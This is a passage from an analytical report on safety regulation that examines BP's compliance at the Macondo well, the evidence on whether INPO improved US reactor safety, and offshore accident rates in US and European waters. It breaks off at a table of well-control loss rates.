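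Rules can also cover the wrong things. In 1990 the Marine Board, a panel of the National Research Council, studied the old regulator's inspections at the regulator's request. It concluded that more inspections with the same checklist would not improve safety, because the list covered equipment while most accidents came from procedures or human error. It still wanted inspectors offshore, partly to push "marginal and inexperienced operators" to meet federal standards. Its criticism applies more to that checklist than to binding rules in general, since rules can also cover procedures, such as how a crew tests a well.

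The complaint that fines come after the deaths is harder to answer. BP had paid penalties for four accidents before Macondo. Supporters of tougher penalties say these were too small and point to Exxon, which spent about $2.1 billion cleaning up after the Exxon Valdez and agreed to pay $900 million to settle civil claims. By its own account, Exxon introduced a company-wide system for managing hazards in 1992 and had no spills from its ships between 2006 and 2009. But the National Commission found that neither the industry nor the government had done enough to apply the lesson of the Exxon Valdez to deepwater drilling. The courts were also slow. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, but the Supreme Court cut the maximum to $507.5 million in 2008, 19 years after the spill.

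Regulators can enforce rules before an accident happens, however. If a rule requires a test, an inspector can penalise a company for skipping it, even if no one has been harmed. The NRC shut down Peach Bottom and fined its owners although the reactors had not had an accident.

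## Did BP comply with the rules at Macondo?

No federal rule required the test that could have stopped the Macondo blowout. BP ran it anyway, on 20 April 2010, but misread the result. Eleven men died that night, and almost five million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico over the next 87 days.

At Macondo, BP obeyed the rules at some steps and broke them at others, and some steps had no rule. People who hold the four views of what prevents disaster interpret this record differently. Where BP obeyed the rules, compliance was not enough, and a company needs something more, such as a better culture, a duty to justify its methods or critical peers. Where BP broke the rules, the regulator failed to enforce them. Where no rule existed, the law had gaps, which Congress and the regulator could have filled.

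Most of the evidence comes from three investigations. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling compares BP's decisions with the regulations then in force. BOEMRE, the bureau that briefly succeeded the Minerals Management Service, published its *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* in 2011. Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, who heard the civil cases without a jury, issued his *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* in 2014. The three investigations broadly agree on what the crew did, but not on why the cement and the blowout preventer failed.

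### Drilling without a margin

Drilling mud must be heavy enough to hold back oil and gas but light enough not to crack the rock. If the rock cracks, mud drains into it, the pressure in the well drops, and gas can enter. Federal rules therefore required a "safe drilling margin" between the weight of the mud and the weight that would crack the rock. The usual margin was 0.5 pounds per gallon, so if the rock would crack at 15 pounds per gallon, the mud could weigh at most 14.5. A company that could not keep the margin stated in its permit had to stop drilling and fix the problem.

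The safe range was narrow at Macondo. In October 2009 gas or oil entered the well (a "kick") while an earlier rig was drilling with almost no margin, and BP drilled another 100 feet to reach stronger rock. BP's expert agreed at the trial that this broke the rule. In March 2010 the Deepwater Horizon's crew took about 30 minutes to notice another kick. A BP geologist blamed a "we can get away with this" attitude.

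On 4 April the rock cracked at 18,260 feet, and all the mud the crew pumped down escaped into it. BP spent five days repairing the damage, then drilled another 100 feet with little or no margin. Barbier found the decision to drill on dangerous and "motivated by profit". The well was then about $60 million over budget, and every extra day cost BP about $1 million.

BP's expert argued that drilling the last 100 feet could not have caused the blowout, because the drilling had ended without disaster days earlier. Barbier saw some merit in this but disagreed. In his account, the drilling left the hole so fragile that debris collected in it, and the debris damaged the steel casing, so the cement went to the wrong place. BSEE, the offshore safety bureau, later issued BP four violation notices for failing to stop when it lost the drilling margin. The Minerals Management Service's engineers had read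 BP's weekly reports during the drilling and noted no deficiencies.

### The cement job

Halliburton pumped the cement that was meant to seal off the reservoir. BP's engineers worried about cracking the rock again, so they planned a small volume of cement, lightened with gas bubbles. This made further losses of mud less likely but a failed seal more likely.

Some of Halliburton's laboratory tests had shown that the foamed cement was unstable. BP had the results of a failed test from February but did not review them, and Halliburton pumped the cement without giving BP the April results. BP had already asked Halliburton to reassign the engineer responsible, whom BP's engineers distrusted, but BP's engineers did not check his work line by line.

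BP also decided not to wait for more centralisers, which hold the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. One manager objected that "it will take ten hrs to install them". After the cement was in place, BP sent home the contractors who could have measured how well it had bonded. The team judged the cement job mainly by whether mud had escaped into the rock, and none had.

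The cement did not seal the reservoir, but nobody knows for certain why. Barbier accepted that the mixture was unstable but found that this did not cause the blowout. He thought the cement had escaped through a break near the bottom of the casing. BOEMRE's investigators thought that mud had probably contaminated the cement or changed places with it, or that the crew had pumped the cement too far.

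Few of these choices broke a specific rule. Regulations required BP to state the type and amount of cement, and to fill the space around the casing to at least 500 feet above the highest oil or gas. No regulation required tests of the mixture, set standards for centralisers or mentioned foamed cement.

Even the 500-foot rule was hard to check. The Chief Counsel's team found that BP's applications left out the depth of the highest oil or gas, so a reviewer could not easily tell whether the cement would reach far enough. The agency also approved three applications in April that gave the volume of cement as 26 barrels, when BP planned to pump 60 and 26 would have been far too little to meet the rule.

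Another regulation required further checks if there were signs of a bad cement job, but a company could satisfy it with a pressure test that did not show whether the cement had sealed. BP ran a test of this general kind, and the well passed.

A broad rule also required cement to "properly control" the pressures and fluids in the rock. After the blowout, BSEE cited BP and Halliburton for breaking it. The rule set a goal, much as British law does, but BP did not have to convince a regulator beforehand that its cement would meet that goal. The clearest evidence that the cement did not meet the goal was that it failed.

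### A permit in less than 90 minutes

Before the Deepwater Horizon could leave Macondo, its crew had to seal the well so that another rig could return later to prepare it for production. This is called temporary abandonment. BP repeatedly changed its plan for the procedure, up to the last minute. The Chief Counsel's team found that BP never formally analysed the plan's risks.

BP's own procedures did not require such an analysis. BP required a rigorous review by outside experts before drilling began, but not once the work was under way. Its system for approving changes covered well design but not procedures such as temporary abandonment. A BP engineer could therefore change the order in which the crew removed the well's barriers, without anyone else reviewing the danger, and still comply with company policy.

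The final plan was to replace the mud with seawater down to about 3,300 feet below the seabed and then set a second cement plug in the seawater. Once the mud was gone, the cement at the bottom would be the only barrier inside the well until the second plug was in place. The blowout preventer would be open while the crew removed the mud, so they would have to notice any trouble in time to close it.

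Regulations required the top of the plug to be within 1,000 feet of the seabed. On 16 April BP asked to put it 3,000 feet down, mainly to protect the place where it wanted to install a lockdown sleeve. Its explanation was 40 words long. The agency could approve an alternative only if it was at least as safe as the normal method, and it approved BP's request in less than 90 minutes.

The engineer who approved the request had spoken to BP and thought installing the sleeve early was a good idea. He admitted that he had no training in how to do so. Agency staff did not address the well's reliance on a single barrier, and no regulation required them to.

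### The Minerals Management Service's weaknesses

The New Orleans office had one drilling engineer to review permits, and he handled several hundred a year. The Chief Counsel's team found that staff lacked experience in petroleum engineering and did not check companies' predictions of underground pressures. The staff could not recall the agency ever rejecting an application because those predictions looked doubtful.

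The regulator had a compliance culture. Its staff saw their job as checking specific requirements, not advising on design. In several cases they noticed that a feature of the Macondo well might be risky but did not suggest a change. One explained that he might be held responsible if his advice caused problems.

Most of the rules were the same for deep and shallow wells, and the regulator's staff routinely granted exceptions for deepwater rigs, mostly on testing blowout preventers. They sometimes refused, as in March 2010, when they rejected BP's request to delay a test. BOEMRE's investigators concluded that neither the approval of BP's original drilling permit nor the exceptions granted with it caused the blowout. The regulator could fine a company up to $35,000 a day for a violation, while BP was paying about $533,000 a day to rent the rig.

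### The misread pressure test

A negative pressure test shows whether a well will stay sealed after the crew removes the drilling mud. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well, releases what remains and watches for a change. If the cement has sealed the reservoir, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows out. If the pressure rises again, oil or gas is probably getting in.

The crew started the test at 4.55 p.m. on 20 April and watched the pressure in the drill pipe. By about 5.30 the readings were clearly wrong. Instead of declaring the test a failure, BP's site leaders moved it to the kill line, a separate pipe between the rig and the blowout preventer. While the crew prepared the second test, the pressure in the drill pipe climbed to 1,400 pounds per square inch and stayed there.

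Nothing flowed from the kill line for 30 minutes, probably because something had blocked it. At 7.55 the site leaders declared the test a success, and Transocean's crew agreed. They attributed the pressure in the drill pipe to a "bladder effect", the idea that heavy mud above a closed rubber seal was pressing on the fluid below. None of the companies defended this explanation at the trial.

BP still had a chance to correct the mistake. At 8.52 one of its site leaders telephoned a senior engineer in Houston and mentioned the two readings. According to BP's interview notes, the engineer replied that a properly arranged test could not give both. But he assumed that the site leader had settled the matter, and neither man stopped the work. Barbier found that the crew still had 36 minutes after the call ended to close the well before gas passed the blowout preventer. BP's published investigation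 left out the call, and Barbier inferred that BP did so to avoid more blame.

According to the Chief Counsel's team, the most notable gap in the regulations was that they neither required a negative test nor explained how to judge one. BP had told the regulator that it would run the test, but neither BP nor Transocean had formally trained its staff to interpret it. Soon after the blowout, the regulator began to require the test and made companies submit their procedures and criteria in advance.

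BP may have broken its permit during the test. BOEMRE's investigators found evidence that it had not followed the procedure the agency approved on 16 April, but BP said it had moved the test to the kill line because the approved procedure specified that line. Barbier thought this question fairly insignificant, but he found that nobody would have misread the test if it had stayed on the drill pipe. If BP's account is right, the crew used the wrong gauge because it followed the permit.

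Barbier did find that BP's handling of the test broke several general duties, including the duty to keep wells under control at all times. The misreading of the test was one of his main reasons for finding BP grossly negligent, according to a lawyers' summary on JD Supra. The lack of a specific rule did not protect BP in court, but it meant an inspector had no standard for judging the test that afternoon.

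### The missed signs of inflow

After the test the crew went back to replacing mud with seawater. By BP's estimate, the pressure in the well fell below that of the reservoir at 8.52, and oil and gas began to enter. Readings on the rig showed unusual changes between 9.01 and 9.14, and a spike at 9.17.

The clearest sign of a kick is that more fluid comes out of a well than the crew pumps in. But the crew was doing several jobs at once and sending fluid to different places, which made the two amounts hard to compare. Workers also had to do basic calculations by hand. BP paid to have the data sent live to Houston, where it had a room of screens for Macondo, but it did not require anyone to monitor the data.

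The crew recognised the kick at about 9.42, when mud was already shooting up through the rig. They sent the flow to a separator that removes gas from mud, although they could have sent it overboard. The separator could not handle the volume, and gas spread across the rig and exploded at about 9.49.

Regulations required trained staff to monitor the well continuously from the rig floor. All the key workers had taken approved well-control courses, but the courses focused on how to respond to a kick during drilling and taught little about how to recognise one. They do not seem to have covered a full blowout. Transocean's manual had no section on controlling a well during temporary abandonment.

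Until 2000 the agency specified the content and length of this training. It then let companies design their own programmes, and BOEMRE's investigators concluded that BP's programme complied with the rule. This counts somewhat against goal-setting regulation, although the old curriculum might not have covered temporary abandonment either.

The case for sharing lessons, as nuclear companies do through INPO, is stronger here. The Chief Counsel's team found that Transocean had recently had a similar near miss elsewhere and had not told the Deepwater Horizon's crew the important lessons from it.

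### The blowout preventer

The crew closed two of the blowout preventer's seals between 9.43 and 9.47, too late to stop the gas already above them. The last defence was the blind shear ram, the blades that cut the drill pipe. It should have closed automatically when the explosion cut off the rig's power and communications.

The ram closed either that night or two days later, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered it, but it did not seal the well. BOEMRE's investigators concluded that the pipe had bent to one side, partly outside the reach of the blades. They found no maintenance fault that explained this. Barbier concluded that poor maintenance had stopped the automatic system from working on the first night, and that the ram would have sealed the well if it had closed then.

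BP and Transocean had broken a specific maintenance rule. Regulations required them to take the blowout preventer apart for a major inspection every three to five years, but its main parts had last been certified in December 2000. Senior workers on the rig knew the inspection was overdue, and a BP audit in September 2009 had found overdue parts. Transocean preferred to repair parts according to their condition rather than on a fixed schedule. In 2006 the agency had found that Transocean's extended use of a blowout preventer without inspection or maintenance helped cause a pollution incident.

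An inspector from the agency visited the rig on 1 April 2010 and reported no violations. The blowout preventer's major inspection was about five years overdue, but that inspection was not on the national checklist that inspectors used. BOEMRE's investigators found no evidence that the visit was incomplete, so an inspector could apparently do the job properly and still miss the overdue inspection.

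### How the well avoided an environmental review

American law requires federal agencies to consider a project's environmental effects before approving it. The fullest study is an environmental impact statement. An agency can use a categorical exclusion to skip the study for a routine type of project, unless special circumstances make harm more likely.

The Minerals Management Service used categorical exclusions to approve BP's exploration plan and its drilling permits. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees environmental reviews, found in its *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) that the agency had written the exclusions in 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling was common. The exclusion for exploration plans did not cover "relatively untested deepwater". But companies had drilled more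 than 3,700 Gulf wells in over 1,000 feet of water by 2010, so officials could argue that Macondo was routine.

The agency had studied oil spills for the region as a whole. In 2007 it estimated a 69 to 86 per cent chance of at least one spill of 1,000 barrels or more over 40 years of production from a group of Gulf leases. It did not expect such spills to be catastrophic. According to a study in 2000, stopping a deepwater blowout could take up to 120 days. Nobody applied these findings to a possible spill from Macondo, partly because the law gave the agency only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan.

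BP used an exemption that the agency allowed, so it did not break the law by drilling without a separate study. The Council on Environmental Quality did not judge whether the agency's reviews were legally adequate. It did recommend more study of individual wells and of unlikely but catastrophic spills.

### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

Companies also needed a plan for cleaning up spills. The agency approved BP's 582-page plan for the Gulf in 2009. The plan listed walruses among the local wildlife, although walruses live in the Arctic.

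In June 2010 members of a House of Representatives subcommittee compared the oil spill response plans of BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell. The same contractor had prepared all five, and they were about 90 per cent identical. Three of them gave contact details for the same wildlife expert, who had died in 2005. A regulator could have discovered the copying by comparing two of the plans, and the expert's death by making one telephone call.

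BP estimated that the worst possible spill from its exploration in this area would be 162,000 barrels a day, and said it could handle 300,000, almost twice as much. According to the Council on Environmental Quality, agency staff compared the two figures.

The actual spill averaged less than 60,000 barrels a day. Government scientists estimated in August 2010 that crews had skimmed about 3 per cent of the oil and burned about 5 per cent, or roughly 4,500 barrels a day. BP captured another 17 per cent with pipes and caps fitted to the leaking well during the emergency. Some shortfall was likely, because skimmers recover less oil from a wide, moving slick than in calm conditions near a source. But BP recovered or burned so little that the approved figure was useless as a guide to what it could do.

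### The tally

The table sorts eleven steps into three groups. "Empty compliance" means BP met a requirement or had the agency's approval without making the well or the Gulf much safer. "Missing rule" means no specific rule covered the decision.

| Step | Specific rule in force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling with little or no margin | Stop if the margin is lost | Broken rule |
| Inspecting the blowout preventer | Take it apart every three to five years | Broken rule |
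| Following the approved test procedure | Keep to the permit | Broken rule, but BP disagreed |
| Checking the finished cement | Test further if there are signs of failure | Empty compliance |
| Placing the upper plug 3,000 feet down | Stay within 1,000 feet unless the agency agrees | Empty compliance |
| Training staff to control the well | Run a company training programme | Empty compliance |
| Reviewing the environmental risk | Study it unless an exemption applies | Empty compliance |
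| Planning for a spill | Have an approved plan | Empty compliance |
| Designing and testing the cement mixture | None | Missing rule |
| Removing the mud with one barrier below | None | Missing rule |
| Running and judging the negative test | None | Missing rule |

In total, there were three broken rules, five cases of empty compliance and three missing rules, but some mattered more than others. A better spill plan would not have prevented the explosion. The missing rules covered the decisions closest to the blowout. The two clearly broken rules may also have mattered, though the investigators disagree about how much.

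BSEE sent BP seven violation notices in October 2011 and five more later. Eight of the twelve concerned specific requirements, such as the drilling margin, and the other four concerned broad duties, such as working safely and keeping the well under control. In 2012 BP also pleaded guilty to crimes arising from the disaster and admitted that its site leaders had supervised the negative test negligently. If the broad duties are counted as rules, BP broke the law at most of the important steps, but the agency cited it for these violations only after the blowout.

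The Chief Counsel's team concluded that more inspectors on the rig would not have prevented the blowout, and that writing a new rule after each accident keeps regulators behind the industry. This seems right about the negative test, because an inspector would have had no rule to apply and perhaps no more training than the crew. It is less convincing about the drilling margin and the overdue inspection, because the agency already had clear rules on both and BP had records that could have shown it was breaking them.

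## Did INPO make American reactors safer?

No American power reactor has melted down since utilities founded INPO in 1979, and reactors shut down unexpectedly far less often than they did then. Supporters of peer policing can cite this record, but it is much harder to show that INPO caused the improvement. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members.

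### How reactor performance changed

Every unplanned emergency shutdown, or scram, tests the equipment and operators that must then keep the fuel cool. In 1980 the median American reactor had 7.3 automatic shutdowns a year. By 2000 the median had been zero for three years in a row, according to *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group.

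Reactors also spend much more time producing electricity. The usual measure is the capability factor, the share of a plant's maximum output that it can produce. The 1995 capability figure in the table comes from Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) and the rest from the Nuclear Energy Institute.

| Measure | 1980 | 1995 | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median capability factor | 62.7% | 82.6% | 91.1% | 93.4% |
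| Unplanned shutdowns, all reactors | 285 (in 1988) | 157 | 92 | 44 |

The average measurable radiation dose per worker also fell, by a factor of eight over about 40 years. In its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026), INPO reported that the median capability factor was above 93 per cent at the end of 2024 and that radiation doses were near their lowest ever.

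These figures measure reliability better than they measure the risk of a disaster. Utilities had a commercial reason to improve them, since INPO executive Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Time in operation can also mislead, because a plant scores better if it postpones a damage inspection that requires a shutdown.

INPO's more recent results are mixed. Shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years. INPO also wants to halve the number of "consequential events", which it regards as precursors of serious ones, from their 2021 level. It wrote in a chapter dated January 2025 that this was "proving to be challenging". A year later, Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Both statements could be true if the early targets were easy, but INPO shares its event data mainly with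 its members, so outsiders cannot readily check.

### The 1998 MIT simulation

The best-known attempt to isolate INPO's effect is a master's thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998). Khan built a computer model of how INPO works and exchanges information with the utilities, then connected it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. Both models used system dynamics, in which the modeller writes equations for how quantities affect one another and a program calculates how they change over time.

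Camacho reports that in the simulation, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even when the work was meant to improve safety. This supports INPO's claim that safety and reliability improve together.

But a simulation can only calculate the consequences of its author's assumptions. If a model assumes that lessons from other plants prevent failures, an organization that spreads those lessons will improve performance in the model. Khan's work makes INPO's influence plausible but doesn't measure it by comparison with real reactors that lacked it. Its results also concern shutdowns and output, which are common enough to model, and provide little evidence about meltdowns.

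### How much does a record without a meltdown prove?

Suppose every reactor has the same small chance *p* of a meltdown each year. The chance of no meltdowns in *n* reactor-years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*). Statisticians commonly reject any value of *p* that would give the observed result less than a 5 per cent chance. The chance of no meltdowns is 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3, so if none has occurred, the highest value of *p* they would accept is about 3/*n*.

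The United States had about 70 reactors in 1980 and about 110 in 1990. The NRC put the number at about 104 for 2007, and the World Nuclear Association's *United States* gives 94 today. That comes to roughly 4,600 reactor-years from 1980 to 2025. The upper limit is therefore 3/4,600, or about 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year. With 94 reactors, that would mean one meltdown every 16 years on average, so the clean record by itself cannot rule out a risk that most people would find alarming.

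Engineers calculate that the real risk is much lower. For six common reactor designs, the Nuclear Energy Institute's figures range from about 1 in 47,000 to 1 in 250,000 a year. To confirm even the highest of these risks in the same way, today's fleet would have to run for about 1,500 years without a meltdown. The calculations also assume that each plant complies fully with the regulations, so they leave out the danger from hidden violations.

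The record before 1980 gives some evidence that American reactors became safer. They had run for roughly 550 reactor-years before the meltdown at Three Mile Island. If the risk had never changed, the chance that the only meltdown would fall in that early period is about 1 in 10. If the partial melting of fuel at the small Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan in 1966 is also counted, the chance that both accidents would fall in that period is about 1 in 100. Both figures overstate the evidence because the utilities founded INPO in response to an accident, so the period before INPO was bound to contain one.

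### Other explanations for the improvement

A Nuclear Energy Institute document credits the utilities' own culture, the NRC, INPO and better risk analysis, and does not try to divide the credit among them. INPO helped review the document.

INPO's effect on safety is hardest to separate from that of stricter federal regulation, which began at the same time. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) describes how the NRC held utilities to tougher operating standards after Three Mile Island, until industry complaints led Congress to demand more flexible oversight in the mid-1990s. Some of the new rules dealt directly with ways a core could melt, including a 1984 rule on control rods that fail to drop into the core and a 1988 rule on the loss of all alternating-current power, the failure that later destroyed the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. The case that INPO improved daily operation is stronger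 than the case that it closed gaps like these.

Risk analysts list the ways a reactor could fail, estimate the probability of each and direct money to the worst. The Nuclear Energy Institute tested the effect by running the NRC's computer models with recent figures for equipment failures and other mishaps, then with figures from around the early 1990s. The calculated risk of core damage was on average 4.3 times lower with the recent figures. The institute attributes the drop to risk analysis, but better parts, stricter inspectors or INPO's advice would also have lowered the failure rates.

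Sales of reactors to specialist operators cannot explain the early gains, because the first sales came in 1999 and about two-thirds of the total rise in the median capability factor since 1980 had happened by 1995. Sales may have contributed to the later gains.

Experience is a better explanation for the 1980s, when many reactors were new and their crews were still learning. But its effect is hard to separate from INPO's, because INPO's main business is passing experience from one plant to another. Closures of weak plants may also have raised the averages. The Nuclear Energy Institute found that closures since 2000 made little difference to the NRC's indicators, but that finding does not cover the closures of the 1990s.

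INPO reports that engineering failures rose in 2014 and operating errors rose in 2016, and that both trends reversed after it sent the industry formal recommendations. This is limited evidence that the recommendations worked, because unusually bad figures are often partly due to chance and often improve anyway.

INPO probably helped make reactors more reliable, but nobody has shown by how much, and the evidence that it prevented a meltdown is even weaker.

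### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

On 5 March 2002, maintenance workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of an American football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked from cracked tubes in the lid, and the boric acid in it had corroded the steel. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* describes this as the near-failure of one of the three barriers between the fuel and the environment. GAO called it the most serious safety issue in the industry since Three Mile Island.

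The hole had caused no problems while the reactor was running, so the usual performance figures gave little warning. But in 1999 workers had to clean the air coolers in the containment building nine times, after several years in which the coolers had needed no cleaning. The workers saw a reddish-brown discolouration, which the owner, FirstEnergy, blamed on rust in the coolers themselves. Nuclear Engineering International reported that FirstEnergy later admitted its staff had noticed all the signs without seeing what they meant together.

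A task force concluded that the owner, the NRC and the industry could have prevented the damage. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, all three had failed to follow up relevant experience from other plants, including two similar cases in 1987. This weakens the strongest part of the case for INPO, which exists largely to make sure that plants learn from one another.

INPO keeps its grades confidential, so the public cannot tell whether it missed the decline at Davis-Besse or warned FirstEnergy in vain, as it had warned Philadelphia Electric about Peach Bottom.

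The NRC did no better. It had let FirstEnergy delay a shutdown meant for finding cracked tubes. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) described the case as the NRC's new oversight system "at its worst". Davis-Besse is therefore a reason not to rely on either INPO or the NRC alone, and it shows that two inspectors can miss the same thing.

### Who governs INPO?

The Union of Concerned Scientists doubts that INPO can be impartial about the companies that pay for its inspections, and INPO's chapter in the NRC report gives that doubt some support. INPO's board consists of utility chief executives and INPO's own head, whom they elect. Utilities help write the standards. An advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry has no vote on the board.

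INPO's defence is that each chief executive wants strict inspections of everybody else's plants. That argument works when one company is careless, but it is weak when all the companies want the same relaxation. In 2021 INPO adopted a lighter system for its best performers, in which the size of the team that visits between full peer reviews depends on a plant's results. INPO said it wanted to concentrate on the riskiest plants and reduce the burden on the others. This may be sensible, but the people who approved it also run the plants that benefit.

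INPO has some protection against collusion. If its staff learn that a utility has not reported breaking a federal rule at a plant, INPO commits to making sure the NRC finds out. It can also suspend a company's membership. Both measures depend on the regulator or the insurer to act further.

### What Fukushima adds

Japan's reactors had run for roughly 1,500 reactor-years without a meltdown before March 2011. The calculation used above for American reactors would have put the upper limit on Japan's meltdown risk at about 1 in 500 per reactor per year. Then three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down within days of one another. The calculation assumes that reactors fail independently, but one tsunami can disable several at once.

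TEPCO held licences from the Japanese regulator and belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which nuclear companies founded after Chernobyl to share lessons and review one another's plants. In 2008 TEPCO's own staff calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the site, but managers asked for further study instead of building defences.

This is evidence against peer review more than against INPO, which did not inspect Japanese plants. At the time, WANO's reviewers mostly examined how people ran a plant and paid little attention to whether its designers had put it high enough above the sea. INPO's methods also emphasize people and management. In 2024 INPO issued a new standard on withstanding external threats such as extreme weather, to fill what it considered a gap.

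German companies had to close reactors after the accident. They had shared an interest in TEPCO's safety, but that had not given anyone the power to make TEPCO build a higher wall.

### The start-ups and the inspection cuts of 2026

It is not yet clear whether that shared interest is enough to bring new reactor companies into INPO. In 2025 the US Department of Energy chose companies to build small test reactors under a pilot programme. The department authorises these reactors itself, so they do not need an NRC licence (Nuclear News, *The progress so far*, 2025). By April 2026 only one of the nine companies in the pilot, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

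Camacho asked all nine about INPO. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy thought joining was possible but made no commitment. An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without answering the question, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

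They have some grounds for waiting. INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants, and Place himself said its role in the pilot programme was unclear. Joining the supplier programme is also different from accepting inspections, so a company that hasn't joined has not refused to let peers inspect a working power station. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven other companies in the new nuclear market and begun talks with five more.

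Reactor development has moved faster than the discussions. Antares and Valar started sustained nuclear reactions in June, and Aalo did so on 4 July, according to Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026). Deployable Energy, from a related federal programme, started its reactor a few days before Aalo, and Oklo started a test reactor in Texas in August. None of the five was on INPO's list of suppliers in April. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies use data from government-authorised test reactors in commercial licence applications, according to Patel's *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (2026).

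Meanwhile the NRC is inspecting existing plants less. On 25 March 2026 it voted for changes that, with others already made or proposed, cut its routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives improved performance since 2000 as a main reason, along with a law and an executive order calling for efficiency. Performance is good. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reported that the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its highest category for 2025.

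The NRC argues that some inspections use a lot of staff time and find very little, but plants may be in good order partly because they expect the inspectors. The NRC also says the new process will record fewer findings of very low safety significance, so the number of recorded findings will fall even if the plants stay the same.

The start-ups are the more revealing test of peer policing. Rees's theory implies that they should want to join INPO, because an accident at any reactor could ruin companies that have little except the hope of future licences. Joining voluntarily would support the theory. If they join only once an insurer asks about INPO, or once federal rules require them to have accredited training, then outside pressure explains much of the behaviour that the theory attributes to mutual dependence.

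The older plants will show whether INPO can maintain standards with a less active regulator behind it, though perhaps not for a long time. Corrosion damaged Davis-Besse for years before anyone found the hole, so a few years of low shutdown figures after 2026 would be weak evidence that the cuts were safe.

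## Do goal-setting rules prevent more accidents than detailed ones?

Offshore drilling allows a better comparison than nuclear power, where every American operator belongs to INPO. Britain replaced most of its detailed offshore rules with safety cases in the 1990s, while the United States kept its detailed rules and added a required management programme, SEMS, only after Macondo. Many companies work in both countries.

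People who favour the British approach often cite the finding in the National Commission's *Lessons Learned* that, from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters. The Commission took its data from associations of drilling contractors and oil producers and, for 2007 to 2009, from a forum of national regulators whose European data covered Britain, Norway and the Netherlands. It thought the gap reflected "differing cultures and regulatory systems", which leaves open how much the law contributed.

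### What the death rate measures

The rate covers all fatal accidents, and few of the victims died in blowouts. About 128 people died in American offshore oil and gas work between 2003 and 2010, many of them in helicopter crashes. *Loss of Well Control Occurrence and Size Estimators, Phase I and II* (Holand, 2017) counts 13 deaths from losses of well control between 2000 and 2015 in the waters of eight countries, including the United States, Britain and Norway. These losses of control range from brief uncontrolled flows to full blowouts. Eleven of the 13 people died at Macondo in 2010 and the other two elsewhere in the Gulf of Mexico. Losses of well control therefore caused at most two of the American deaths from 2004 to 2009, and none of the European ones.

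The risk of disaster can be high even when few people die in blowouts. Drilling Contractor's *Absence of fatalities in blowouts encouraging in MMS study of OCS incidents* (2007) appeared less than three years before the Macondo blowout. Europe's rate was low partly because no very large accident happened in those six years. In the 1980s, Europe had the Piper Alpha disaster and the capsizing of Norway's Alexander Kielland platform, which killed 123 people.

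Differences in reporting could move the ratio either way. The National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023) found that American records of hours worked were inconsistent or incomplete before about 2010, and missing hours make a death rate look too high. Missing deaths have the opposite effect. Southerly's *Offshore oil and gas worker fatalities are underreported by federal safety agency* (2021) reported that nearly half the known deaths in the Gulf from 2005 to 2019 fell outside the regulator's reporting criteria. Of those 83 deaths, 24 were labelled "non-occupational", according to the blog Bud's Offshore Energy. These problems mainly affect the regulators' figures. The two industry associations collected their own figures, but the producers' association covers only its members.

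Vinnem (2023), in *Worldwide improvement in offshore risk levels*, notes that some statisticians count only working hours, while others add the off-duty hours that people spend offshore, which roughly halves the accident rate. Mixing the two methods could create a twofold gap where none existed, though there is no sign that the Commission did this. Vinnem also found that from 2010 to 2020 Norway had by far the lowest death rate of the forum's members that reported any deaths, but the highest rate of severe injuries. Norwegian workers may have been severely injured more often, or Norway may have counted more injuries as severe. Vinnem could not tell whether the countries used the same definition.

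Reporting errors probably can't explain all of a fourfold gap, but the law is not the only other explanation. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) notes that offshore workers in the United States do not belong to unions, whereas British and Norwegian workers have a formal role in developing and carrying out safety rules. The Gulf also has many small independent operators alongside the international companies. In Vinnem's figures for the producers' association, the rate of deaths in everyday accidents fell by a factor of ten between 2004 and 2021. The association's members work under many kinds of law, so much of that improvement probably had other causes.

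### How often crews lose control of a well

*Loss of Well Control Occurrence and Size Estimators for Alaska OCS* (2014), a study for BOEM, the American offshore leasing bureau, comes closer to measuring the danger of a blowout. In the table, a well-year is one well in service for one year, and an intervention is work on a well after it has been drilled.

| Losses of well control | US Gulf of Mexico | North Sea |
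|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 wells drilled | 3.45 | 2.99 |
| During production, per 1,000 well-years | 0.106 | 0.051 |
| During interventions, per 1,000 well-years | 0.314 | 0.355 |
| Time by which half had ended | 200 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Time by which 90 per cent had ended | 8 days | 20 days |

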